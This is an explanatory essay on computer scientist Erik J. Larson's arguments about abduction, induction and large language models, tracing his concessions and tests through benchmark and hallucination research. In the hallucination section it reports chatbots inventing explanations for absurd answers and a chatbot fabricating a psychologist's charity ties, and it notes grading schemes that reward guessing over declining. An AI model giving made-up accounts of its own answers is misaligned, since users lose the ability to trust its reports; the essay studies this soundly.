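# Erik J. Larson on ChatGPT and large language models

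## What Larson argued before ChatGPT

Erik J. Larson (born 1971) is an American computer scientist and writer best known for *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, which Harvard University Press published in April 2021. As a philosophy graduate student, he taught himself to program and took a job at Cycorp, a company in Austin, Texas, that tries to give computers common sense by having people write it down as facts and rules. He later founded two companies with funding from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. He specializes in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with text and speech. In August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT appeared, he launched a Substack newsletter called Colligo. Mind Matters' *Against the Tyranny of Data* traces the name to the Latin for "coming together" and quotes his opening post, in which he promised to "show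 the problems with our data-driven world." Much of his writing since then about large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, has appeared there, and it is hard to understand without the book.

### Deduction, induction and abduction

Larson follows the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) in sorting human and machine reasoning into three kinds. A wet street can illustrate all three.

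Deduction applies a rule to a case to get a result, which must be true if the premises are. Rain makes streets wet and it is raining, so the street is wet. Induction infers a rule from many cases. The street got wet every time it rained, so rain makes streets wet, though a single exception can disprove the rule. Abduction starts from the result and guesses at a cause. Rain makes streets wet and the street is wet, so perhaps it rained. Larson gives the deductive and abductive examples himself in an interview, FARSIGHT's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Myth?*, and adds that the cause may be a broken fire hydrant, so the reasoner has to keep checking the guess against further observation. TechTalks' review, *Abductive inference*, extends the example. The sun is out and the sidewalk is dry, which counts against rain, and a street-washing tanker is parked down the road, so the reasoner concludes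 that the tanker wet the street.

Taken as strict logic, abduction is an error. Law & Liberty's *Artificial Unintelligence* points out that it has the form of a textbook fallacy, affirming the consequent: if A then C; C; therefore A. Peirce's own schema avoids the error by concluding to no more than a suspicion:

- A surprising fact, C, turns up.
- If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
- So there is reason to suspect A.

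Here C is the wet street under a clear sky and A is the tanker. The hypothesis already appears in the second line, so somebody must have thought of it before the inference began, and the schema cannot describe how new ideas arise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt raised this problem in 1958, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*. Peirce, however, placed abduction at the stage of inquiry where people come up with theories. Most philosophers now use the word for a later stage, where people assess the theories they have, and often call it inference to the best explanation.

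Larson often defines abduction as "hypothesis generation," but he also describes it as guessing which of an effectively infinite number of hypotheses are plausible. The difference matters for machines because a program might be good at ranking explanations it is given but very bad at coming up with its own.

### The argument of the book

A reviewer for the Independent Institute boils the book down to two premises and a conclusion, which run roughly as follows:

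1. Human-level intelligence requires abduction.
2. Nobody knows how to program abduction.
3. So computers do not have human-level intelligence.

Larson also concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do, is not in sight. The "myth" of the title is the belief that AGI is inevitable. He does not call AGI impossible. He told FARSIGHT that nature produced general intelligence, so people should eventually be able to do the same. His argument does not depend on a theory of consciousness. In *Hyping AI Hinders Innovation* (2021), a Mind Matters podcast interview, he said that he had deliberately kept questions about the nature of mind out of the book. It was enough for his purposes, he said, that people form hypotheses and programmers cannot get computers to do it.

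The first premise depends on abduction being everywhere. William Hasselberger's New Atlantis review, *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, collects Larson's examples. They include Copernicus putting the sun at the center and Edgar Allan Poe's detective Dupin working out from a strange voice and a body stuffed up a chimney that the murderer was an orangutan, but also everyday acts such as following a conversation or recognizing an azalea. The Independent Institute reviewer fairly complains that abduction becomes a catch-all for human intelligence. Defining abduction so broadly makes the first premise easier to defend, but it also makes it harder to say what a machine would have to do to prove the second one wrong.

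Larson bases the second premise on the history of the field. Early AI researchers wrote rules, which is deduction. From about 2000, the web supplied enormous amounts of text and images, and the field turned to machine learning, which he classes as induction. A few researchers did work on abduction directly. But Larson told TechTalks that the abductive logic programming of the 1980s and 1990s was a variant of deduction, and that Bayesian networks, which link causes and effects by probabilities, are a variant of induction. He is equally doubtful of systems that combine deduction and induction, such as IBM's Watson, which beat champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* He said the three kinds of inference are "formally distinct," so combining two of them cannot produce the third.

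### Why more data would not close the gap

In 2021, TechTalks asked Larson about the view of Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, that researchers should stick to methods that improve as data and computing power grow. Larson answered that a learning system can only draw inferences that are "in the data, so to speak," and that people constantly draw inferences that go beyond it.

Larson makes his fuller case in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, where he calls machine learning "automated induction." A system receives examples, such as photographs labeled HORSE, and adjusts itself until it produces the right labels. After that, it can use only the clues it can extract from new inputs by itself, a limit Larson calls the empirical constraint. He illustrates it with a program that tags company names. When a passage describes a company called Blue Box that has given its operating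 system the same name, a reader sees immediately which mentions refer to the product. The program cannot use that context, so it labels the product as the company.

Larson also describes a frequency assumption: the more often a pattern appears, the more it counts. Systems that rely on it handle rare cases poorly. For example, when somebody caught in a blizzard posts "Get me some sunscreen!", an advertising system takes the post literally, because its data contains far more literal requests than sarcastic ones, and misses the chance to sell battery-heated socks. Another problem is saturation, in which accuracy levels off as data accumulates. If it levels off too low, Larson concludes, machine learning cannot solve the problem at all. He cites Peter Norvig of Google, who said in 2013 that extra data was already bringing less benefit than before.

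These arguments rest on an old philosophical objection to induction, that the past is no guide to exceptions. Larson cites Bertrand Russell's turkey, which grows more confident of its regular meals until it is killed on Christmas Eve. His scientific example is Copernicus. Larson told Mind Matters that astronomers had spent centuries fitting observations to an earth-centered model, and that the first sun-centered model predicted the sky less well. A learning system trained on those observations would have refined the earth-centered model, even though it was wrong.

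These points are not equally strong. The Copernicus example is a real difficulty for any system that only extrapolates. The saturation argument is a forecast about where performance curves flatten, and Larson could not have known in 2021 where they would flatten for language. The Blue Box example depends on how a particular kind of tagger worked.

### Two readings of the thesis

Larson's second premise can mean two quite different things, and he moves between them.

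On what may be called the engineering reading, Larson's claim is that nobody yet knows how to build abduction. Speaking as someone who designs such systems, he told Mind Matters, "Nobody has a clue." This claim describes the current state of the art, so it would no longer be true once somebody succeeded, even by accident and without a theory of why it worked.

The stronger reading is that no system trained by induction can perform abduction, however large it gets. Viraj Kulkarni, reviewing the book for The Wire Science, took Larson to argue that abduction does not reduce to deduction or induction, so today's systems could never reach general intelligence. Plenty in the book supports this reading. Larson writes that machine learning stays inadequate "no matter how fast computers get," and that attempts to combine deduction and induction are "always doomed to fail." He was a little more guarded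 in his talk at the COSM technology conference that November. According to Mind Matters' *Harvard U Press Computer Science Author Gives AI a Reality Check* (2021), he called the quest for AGI "doomed to failure" without a fundamental innovation.

The stronger reading needs much more support than the engineering one, and the book provides little of it. The Independent Institute reviewer observes that Larson shows that abduction is hard to program but never that it is impossible, and suggests that the subtitle, *Why Computers Can't Think the Way We Do*, should have said "Don't" instead of "Can't." The claim that abduction is irreducible comes from Peirce, and an entry in The Commens Encyclopedia (2000), a reference work on Peirce, expresses doubt that he argued for it convincingly.

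Even if he did, a difference between forms of argument does not show that a machine must reason inductively just because its *training* was inductive. Induction and abduction are also harder to separate than Larson's scheme requires. The main article on abduction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of someone who has seen many gray elephants and no others, and infers that all elephants are gray because that would best explain the observations. This inference is abductive even though the evidence for it is statistical. The philosopher Gilbert Harman went further in 1965 and treated induction as a special type of abduction. If he was right, calling machine learning "only induction" proves less than Larson supposed.

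### What machines were supposed to find hard

Some of Larson's hard cases came from the physical world, such as self-driving cars and a robot on a Manhattan street. Most came from language, including jokes, sarcasm, metaphor, and a simple story about a man buying groceries. In *Ghosts in the machine*, Broad (2021) singles out a translation problem that the researcher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel posed decades ago, "the box is in the pen." Google Translate still rendered "pen" in French as *stylo*, a writing pen, even though a box would not fit inside one.

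Larson also relied on Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that takes everyday knowledge to resolve. Hasselberger's review in The New Atlantis gives an example of this type, borrowed from the philosopher John Haugeland: "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet." Grammatically, "it" could be the coat or the tub. Readers decide by asking which meaning would explain what the speaker did. Wet coats drip and bathtubs catch drips, so a wet coat explains the action, while a wet tub is no reason to put a coat in it. This inference follows Peirce's schema, and readers make it almost instantly. A full Winograd schema also has a twin sentence that reverses the answer. Here, changing "wet" to "empty" makes "it" refer to the bathtub. Since both sentences contain the same two nouns, the twin is meant to catch programs that merely associate words.

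William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher who admired the book, wrote in *Review of Erik Larson's THE MYTH OF ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE* (2021) that machines did no better than chance on such sentences. That claim was probably already out of date, and Dembski later changed his mind about what language models can do.

Larson's broader standard for machine intelligence was the Turing test. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine counts as intelligent if a judge, conversing by text, cannot tell it from a person. Turing had earlier recognized that mathematicians need insight, which no mechanical procedure supplies, and Larson thinks he went wrong by later reducing intelligence to problem-solving. Larson still accepted the test but objected to passing it with tricks. In 2014 the chatbot Eugene Goostman fooled a third of its judges in five-minute conversations by posing as a Ukrainian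 teenager with imperfect English, and Larson calls it a fraud. When FARSIGHT asked whether people keep moving the goalposts, he replied that Turing's test "still holds" and that a legitimate test of language understanding would convince him that an AI was intelligent.

Hasselberger thought this standard too low. He wrote in The New Atlantis that resolving an ambiguous sentence has a definite right answer, so one could imagine training an algorithm on a dataset to do it. He meant this as a reason to look beyond abduction to what it takes to care about anything, but it was also a reason to doubt that Larson's tests required more than induction.

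### Language models in 2021

In the book, Larson called the state of machine reading comprehension "pitiful." In his Mind Matters interview, he called GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, a "mindless language model" that did not understand what it was doing and would never write a novel. He said it might, however, become just good enough to flood the world with divisive tweets or destabilize a market. Even so, he told TechTalks that he was then combining models like GPT-3 with knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things, to improve search and question answering.

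An LLM is a neural network, in effect a very long calculation governed by billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers give it huge quantities of text, split into small pieces called tokens, and have it predict each next token. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right tokens more probable. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems. When a user asks something, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, a program picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. The model computes each answer afresh from its weights rather than looking up a stored reply in a database, as people often imagine. It can still reproduce some passages from its training text, and many products now let it search the web as a separate step. Floridi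 (2025) calls this design the "token-completion paradigm." Pietsch, in *Nothing New Under the Sun*, agrees with Larson that the predictions rest on induction.

In *After AI*, a 2026 Colligo post, Larson explains that a mechanism called attention lets a model relate the words across a whole sequence to one another at once. An LLM therefore uses the context that the old tagger had to ignore, which bears directly on the Blue Box problem. In the same post he grants that models went on to answer the hard language questions from his book. In 2021 he had told Mind Matters that no machine could have "just ingested a million prior conversations to figure out what to say next."

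## What Larson concedes to language models and what he still holds

ChatGPT impressed Larson early but did not change his mind about where AI was heading. *Mythic AI is Dangerous* (Mind Matters, September 2023) quoted a Colligo post in which he called LLMs "certainly impressive" but said that they still only generate word sequences drawn from human writing on the web. He said they could not drive a car or operate in the natural world, and he doubted that anyone was building general intelligence, though he left open whether some future AI could reach it.

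A month later he conceded more in a talk at the Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey, at the invitation of the science writer John Horgan. According to Horgan (2023), in *Cutting Through the ChatGPT Hype*, ChatGPT had surprised Larson and, he suspected, its designers. It had solved language problems that Larson, when he wrote his book, had not expected to be solved soon, and it could easily pass the Turing test unless the judge knew how to trip it up.

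Larson had started his career believing that a program would need abduction to handle language, and therefore a world model, meaning broad knowledge of how things work. The success of language models led him to ask whether enough data and computing power could simulate intelligence without either, and he concluded that they could not. He argued that ChatGPT failed unpredictably because it had no world model to check its answers against, and that it was probably a dead end for building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. In his 2021 book he had said that machines could not do these language tasks at all. By 2023 he was saying that they usually could, but that nobody could tell in advance when they would fail.

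### What became of his tests

Larson had relied on Winograd schemas, ambiguous sentences that require everyday knowledge to interpret. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed them in 2010 as a replacement for the Turing test. A program sees one sentence from a pair, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large," and must decide whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. Guessing should score 50%, and people should score close to 100%.

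*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how quickly programs overcame the challenge. At a competition in 2016, no program did much better than chance. In May 2019 a system built on a language model got 72.5% of a standard set of 273 sentences right, and that November another got 90.1%. Larson's book came out 17 months later. He still relied on sentences of this kind in his COSM talk in November 2021, and Mind Matters (2021) reported that computers had "an incredibly hard time" with them.

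Several of the people who created the challenge worked on the 2022 paper, and they do not think solving it shows common sense. Levesque tried to rule out word association. He would have excluded a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because it was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. But it was hard to say which associations should count, or which body of text to check for them. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned in a 2011 email that engineers would find clever ways to pass the challenge without solving the problem of understanding.

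This gives Larson only limited help. If statistical clues were enough to solve the Winograd schemas, the schemas never required abduction and were poor evidence for his thesis. If they did require abduction, systems trained by induction were already performing it before his book appeared.

Language models took longer to pass the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran it in the three-party form Turing first described. An interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and after at most five minutes had to say which was the person. The participants were 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a site that recruits study participants. Jones and Bergen analyzed 1,023 games. Two of the models played both with and without instructions to adopt a persona,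 and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, served as a check that interrogators were paying attention. The table shows the share of games in which interrogators took each machine for the human.

| Machine | Overall | Students | Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
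| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 did significantly better than chance in both groups, so interrogators picked it more often than they picked the real person.

Larson had told FARSIGHT that a legitimate test of language understanding would convince him that a machine was intelligent. This one probably would not qualify. The persona was a 19-year-old who likes video games, writes short slangy messages and does not pretend to know much about the world. That looks a lot like the trick Larson objected to in Eugene Goostman, the chatbot that posed as a Ukrainian teenager. Jones and Bergen reply that tricks alone cannot win a three-party test, because the machine has to seem more human than an actual human. The reply is good but incomplete. Some interrogators chose ELIZA because it seemed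 too rude or sarcastic to be an AI, so a machine can win just because its style doesn't fit people's idea of a chatbot. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Jones and Bergen themselves call the test a measure of humanlikeness and not a direct measure of intelligence.

### From inference to generalization

By then Larson was looking for a different standard. *Machine Intelligence and Reasoning* (Mind Matters, 2024) responds to reports about Strawberry, an OpenAI project to build models that reason. Larson argued that LLMs do much of what they do well because they took in the answers during training. He contrasted this with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet released in 2019. The puzzles require only basic notions, such as counting and the fact that objects do not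 vanish for no reason. The test puzzles are private, so a model cannot have memorized them. Larson said that a five-year-old could solve most of them, yet the best AI score was 34%.

That same month, Larson made one of his largest concessions. He wrote in Mind Matters' *From Data to Thoughts* (2024) that LLMs "have already solved part of the mystery of cognition," because they produce fluent, grammatical language without being given rules of grammar. He thought solving the rest would require a world model and a way to handle whole propositions, so that a system could evaluate a thought as well as generate the words for it.

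In May 2025 Larson revised his account of intelligence. He wrote in Mind Matters' *The Fiction of Generalizable AI* (2025) that his book had dealt almost exclusively with inference, and that intelligence is really "inference plus learning." He now focused on how far a system could generalize, using a scale from Chollet. Local generalization means handling new examples of a familiar task, such as telling cats from dogs in photographs the system has not seen. Broad generalization means handling a whole family of tasks and unexpected situations, such as making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Extreme generalization, which only living things have shown, means handling situations that share only an abstract structure with anything met before. A test of generalization also has to be new to the developers, since they may otherwise have built the answer into the system.

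Larson knew this would look like moving the goalposts, and he addressed the charge in Mind Matters' *Part 2* (2025). IBM's engineers designed the computer Deep Blue to win at chess, he wrote, while Garry Kasparov, the champion it beat, had to use general intelligence to learn the game. So skill at a task is good evidence of intelligence in a person but weak evidence in a machine. The distinction is reasonable, but Larson had once accepted Turing's test, and he now listed "Turing's playful imitation game" alongside chess as another narrow skill.

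He also wrote that progress toward real generalization "is nil," because the best systems essentially failed the latest versions of ARC. He was right about the results at the time. In "ARC-AGI-2," Chollet and colleagues (May 2025) reported a score of 3% for OpenAI's o3 on the second version. By December 2025, the best scores on that version had passed 50%. Larson had picked ARC because nobody could pass it from memory, so he cannot easily attribute these scores to memorized answers. They clearly show some progress toward generalization, though they do not show that a machine can make coffee in a strange kitchen.

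### "Wide AI"

In September 2025 Larson published a three-part series on Mind Matters, a site run by the Discovery Institute, a think tank where he is a fellow. The first part, Mind Matters' *Surprise* (2025), reprints a 2016 essay in which he argued that AI is just automation. It also introduces "Wide AI," his category for LLMs, which he says have a broad conversational range and are neither narrow AI, which does one job, nor AGI. In the second part, Mind Matters' *Wide AI, While Still Just Automation, Is a Genuine Advance* (2025), he calls Wide AI "an obvious innovation" but insists that the models are "induction engines, not minds."

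Larson argues that building any AI system begins with two steps. Engineers first represent a problem in a form a computer can handle, such as a chessboard as a tree of possible moves. Then they specify a finite series of operations to run on that representation. This ties the system to its domain, which is why Deep Blue could not play checkers. In an LLM, the representation is text split into tokens, and the operations calculate a prediction of the next token. Larson concludes that the LLM's breadth comes from scale and that it has not escaped the limits of earlier systems.

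By this reasoning, every computer program is narrow no matter what it can do, because every program has a representation and a specification. No result could then count against the claim. The comparison with chess is also weaker than it looks, because Deep Blue's engineers specified how to play chess, while an LLM's engineers specify how to learn from text and don't write rules for tasks such as resolving a pronoun.

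Larson read the disappointing reception of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that summer, as a sign that making models bigger had reached its limits. The later ARC scores show that progress continued, although they do not show how much of it came from larger models.

### "After AI"

In his most recent verdict, the mid-2026 post *After AI*, Larson gives the models more credit for what they can do but is more dismissive of how they do it. He grants that AI made a "quantum jump" in his own field, language processing, but finds the idea behind it, attention, disappointing. Attention freed networks from having to read a text step by step, which he calls "a tweak," nothing like special relativity. OpenAI then beat everyone, including Google, whose researchers had published the idea, by spending huge sums on computing and capturing a huge share of the writing on the internet.

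According to Larson, that writing included *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, and he says he belongs to a class action against Anthropic over it. The book's inclusion also complicates his concession that the models answered its hard questions, because their training data may have included those questions and his discussion of them. The Winograd results are better evidence on this point because they came before the book.

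"We didn't learn anything interesting about ourselves," he writes, adding that cognitive science has gained nothing. This seems to conflict with his remark in 2024 that LLMs had solved part of the mystery of cognition. He is right that a machine can do a task without doing it the way people do. But if a system can learn to answer hard language questions by predicting text, we have at least learned something about what those questions require, and Larson's book had said they required something else. He does not mention abduction in the post, so he doesn't say whether he was wrong about what the questions require or about what the machines can do.

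He also seems undecided about how original the models are. In Mind Matters' *Just When Human Reason is Most Productive — AI Makes Things Up* (2025), he says that the linguist Emily Bender "went too far" in calling them stochastic parrots, because they produce new combinations of words. In *After AI* he leaves open whether they are parrots or some kind of alien intelligence, and describes them as regurgitating human writing.

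Larson has not changed his view of induction. His next book, *Augmented Human Intelligence* (Larson and Ng, 2027), written with the investor and entrepreneur Chee-We Ng for MIT Press, argues for systems that support human judgment instead of autonomous superintelligent agents. The publisher's description attributes the output of most leading models to "statistical induction at scale," with no grasp of meaning or purpose. The book is not out yet. Larson wrote that he expected it in January, but a bookseller lists it for May 11, 2027.

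### What he thinks the dangers are

Because Larson does not believe that current AI leads to superintelligence, he regards fear of superintelligence as a distraction. He told his audience at Stevens that stories about machines turning sentient and nasty, like HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, draw attention away from "very real dangers." These include misinformation, such as fake speeches and videos that could disrupt elections, and autonomous weapons. Horgan reports that Larson knew of a company designing submarines that could carry out a mission after losing contact with their operators, and that he feared "placing humanity's future into the hands of these systems." In a podcast interview summarized on Mind Matters' *Erik J. Larson* page, he also said that bad actors with powerful AI could bring down banks and power grids.

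His dismissal works best against scenarios in which a machine "comes alive" and acquires its own motives. It works less well against the worry that people will lose control of capable systems, since that could happen without sentience. Larson's submarine, for example, has no inner life, but it is dangerous because it can act when nobody can stop it.

By 2026 he was writing less about weapons and more about how AI affects the people who use it. In *After AI* he calls worries about deskilling and stunted human development justifiable, and describes the 2020s as a decade in which power is concentrating and agency is shrinking. He does not expect regulation or public pressure to achieve more than "token restraints" because, as far as he can tell, almost everyone who writes anything now uses the models.

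## Why Larson says language models fail

Larson made his main case against ChatGPT in the October 2023 talk at Stevens, where he also admitted that it had surprised him. According to Horgan, he objected that ChatGPT occasionally "becomes a completely insane thing," and that when asked to explain a ridiculous answer, it makes up an explanation. Ordinary mistakes did not trouble him much, since people make them too. He compared the program to a boat that keeps springing leaks, and said its designers can plug each hole but need a boat that doesn't leak.

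### Hallucination

Larson called this flaw "fatal." He saw "no principled way to say beforehand" which kinds of question ChatGPT would get wrong, so people could not work around its failures or trust it with crucial tasks. A year later, he wrote in Mind Matters that the flaw arises because a language model has no "truth model" to check its predictions against.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a more exact account. (Three of the four worked at OpenAI.) They begin with a task that is easier than writing, which is sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can double as a sorter: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above some threshold, and reject it otherwise. They then prove that a model that sorts badly must also write falsehoods:

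error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false. The sorting error rate comes from a test in which half the statements are valid and half are errors. |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors, which is tiny for a fact such as a birthday, where 364 dates are wrong. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Training a model to predict text pushes δ toward zero. So where nothing distinguishes true statements from false ones, a well-trained predictor will produce false ones, even if every sentence it learned from was true.

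Birthdays show how large the effect can be. Suppose the training text states birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those statements concern people whose birthdays appear only once. A statistical rule that goes back to Alan Turing estimates the chance that the next item will be new as the share of items seen exactly once, here 20%. So about 20% of the birthdays in further text of the same kind will belong to people whose birthdays the model has never read. Nothing in its training text favors any of the 365 possible dates for these people, so it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. If it states birthdays for such people as often as further text would, nearly 20% of all the birthdays it states will be false. The paper's theorem subtracts small corrections, leaving a minimum of about 18% in this example.

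Language models have no trouble with Einstein's birthday, because it appears so often in their training text. But when DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for Kalai's birthday, and told to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026), the same four researchers contrast one-off facts with recurring regularities such as grammar, which a model can learn without such errors, and this explains why false answers are so often grammatical.

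This account differs from Larson's on the cause. The proof does not depend on predicting one word at a time, and Kalai and colleagues point out that human speakers also produce one word at a time. But the proof does not answer his complaint about truth. *Innovation* (2026), a later theory paper, notes that an earlier version of the framework has no "semantic" notion of truth. In that version, a statement counts as a fact if it belongs to the text the model is learning, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only when it produces something that Wikipedia does not contain. The 2025 paper assumes that the training text is true. Neither version gives the model the connection to the world outside the text that Larson says is missing.

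Kalai and colleagues think hallucination is avoidable. Their minimum applies to a base model, a model trained only to predict text. A program that looked up a fixed list of questions, did arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. They argue that models keep guessing because developers grade them like students in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess beats declining. They propose telling the model that it will lose, say, nine points for a mistake. A guess that is 95% likely to be right then has an expected score of 0.5, but one that is 80% likely has an expected score of −1, so the model should decline.

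OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on a test of short factual questions. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of them and got 26% wrong, while the older o4-mini declined 1% and got 75% wrong. But o4-mini was right slightly more often, 24% of the time against 22%, so a ranking by accuracy would put it first. Declining more often greatly reduced errors, but the newer model was still wrong more often than right on the questions it answered.

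In his 2024 essay, Larson dismissed reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of further training, as a filter that doesn't change the model's weights. He was mistaken, because this training does change the weights, and so it can change when a model answers or declines.

There is therefore a principled way to identify the kinds of question that will cause trouble. Obscure facts with no pattern behind them are risky, and so are problems that are hard to compute. Larson's argument is stronger for individual questions, because a user cannot see how often a particular fact appeared in the training text.

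By 2025 Larson had his own theory of where language models make errors. His Mind Matters essay *Why AI Breaks Down Where Human Creativity Begins* (2025) starts with Ask Martin, a chatbot modeled on the psychologist Martin Seligman. While advising someone with a broken back, the chatbot claimed that Seligman had worked with the Reeve Foundation, which Seligman had never heard of. Larson says that a language model can make its statements fit with other statements, which he calls coherence, but can never achieve correspondence, which is fit with the facts. In the second part of the essay, also in Mind Matters, he adds that confabulation becomes more likely past a "correspondence horizon," the point where people go beyond established knowledge and make discoveries.

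That is hard to reconcile with his claim in 2023 that nobody could say beforehand where the trouble would be. His example doesn't fit the theory very well either. Which charities Seligman has worked with is an obscure fact, like someone's birthday, rather than a frontier of discovery, and Kalai's account predicts the error better than Larson's.

Hallucination has become less common. In November 2025 Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent testing company, launched a set of difficult factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its index subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. At launch the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they were right barely more often than wrong. In the company's 2026 rankings, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46. Fable 5.1 has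 the highest accuracy, 68%, which implies that it gets about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy is no higher than that, so it gets at most about 14% wrong. That is a big improvement in a year, but still far too many errors for crucial work that nobody checks.

### Invented causes

Larson's most specific example was a task called event causality identification, in which a program reads a passage that mentions two events and must determine whether one caused the other. In his example, a woman returns to her workplace with a gun minutes after her employer has suspended her, kills two people and critically injures a third. ChatGPT correctly connects the suspension to the shooting, but Larson said it also tends to connect unrelated events and will make up a story to link them. He took this as a sign of "some sort of fundamental problem."

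Gao, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT a Good Causal Reasoner?*, use the same shooting to introduce the task. In March and April 2023 they tested four OpenAI models on three collections of documents with known causal links. They asked the models whether two events in a passage were causally related, without worked examples. For comparison, they trained BERT, a much smaller language model, on labeled examples of the task. The table gives the share of pairs that GPT-4 and BERT judged correctly.

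| Collection | GPT-4, causal pairs | GPT-4, unrelated pairs | BERT, causal pairs | BERT, unrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EventStoryLine | 94.7% | 41.4% | 59.5% | 83.6% |
| Causal-TimeBank | 97.4% | 39.1% | 46.4% | 87.8% |
| MAVEN-ERE | 92.4% | 33.9% | 75.7% | 86.9% |

GPT-4 missed very few real causes, but it also labeled roughly 60% of the unrelated pairs as causal. In Causal-TimeBank, where unrelated pairs greatly outnumber causal ones, only 6% of the causal links it reported were real. Gao and colleagues suspect this comes from the training text, because people often write that one thing led to another but rarely write that two things were unrelated.

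So Larson described the failure accurately, but it may not be fundamental. On a separate set of everyday examples, GPT-4 picked the right cause or effect from two options 98.1% of the time. When it had to judge each option separately, it rejected only 38.5% of the wrong ones. It could evidently tell which link was more plausible, but it accepted wrong ones too easily. The prompt also made a big difference. With six worked examples, the older text-davinci-003 recognized 18% of the unrelated pairs in EventStoryLine. With 52, most of them unrelated pairs, it recognized 77% and still got 72% of the causal ones. That looks more like a badly set threshold than an inability to tell causes from coincidences. All of these models date from early 2023 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform.

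### A model of the world

Larson attributes these failures to the lack of a world model. When an answer sounds absurd, he said, ChatGPT has "nothing that it can fall back on." Nautilus' *Who's Smarter, AI or a 5-Year-Old?* gives an example of the knowledge he means, a small child's ability to work out that a glass rolled off a table will fall and break.

AI researchers disagree about whether a network can learn such knowledge from text. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes both positions in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that a network learning to predict text accurately is "learning a world model," because the text depends on the world it describes. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never approximate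 human intelligence.

Some of the best evidence for Sutskever's side comes from the board game Othello. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict moves from lists of moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They could then read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that would be legal there, showing that it had built a model of the board and was using it to make predictions.

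Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a less encouraging result in 2024. They trained a network on turn-by-turn directions from New York taxi rides, and it learned to give legal turns almost every time. But it had learned a bad map of the city. The map they reconstructed from its predictions included streets that do not exist, and its directions became much worse when they forced it to take detours. Both networks were far smaller than a chatbot, so these experiments show what prediction can produce, but not what any particular chatbot has learned.

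Mitchell's own evidence comes from full-sized models. She describes a word problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average." The kiwis' size doesn't affect the answer, which is 190. In 2025 researchers at Apple found that every model they tested did substantially worse on problems with distractions like this. Mitchell concludes that whatever world models these systems have "are not like ours."

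Her conclusion is more defensible than Larson's "nothing." Models also have more ways to check their answers than they did in 2023. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK," answered either two or three in each of ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, went through the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. This kind of checking is modest and would not have caught Ask Martin's claim about the Reeve Foundation.

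### Small worlds and large ones

In his February 2025 Colligo post *The AI Enthusiast's Fantasy*, Larson gave a more general reason to expect machines to fail. He drew on *Radical Uncertainty*, a book by the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A "small world" problem has known rules and a well-defined best outcome, as in poker. Most of life takes place in a large world, where people may not be able to list the possible outcomes, let alone give them probabilities.

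The full post, which Mind Matters reprinted as *Why Humans Aren’t That Biased, and Machines Aren’t That Smart* (2025), connects this to a distinction between puzzles and mysteries. More information brings a puzzle closer to its solution. A mystery begins with the question "What's going on here?" and calls for insight and abduction. Larson thinks AI researchers hope to turn every mystery into a puzzle, which he considers impossible. LLMs are still puzzle solvers in his view, because they get better with more data and computing power.

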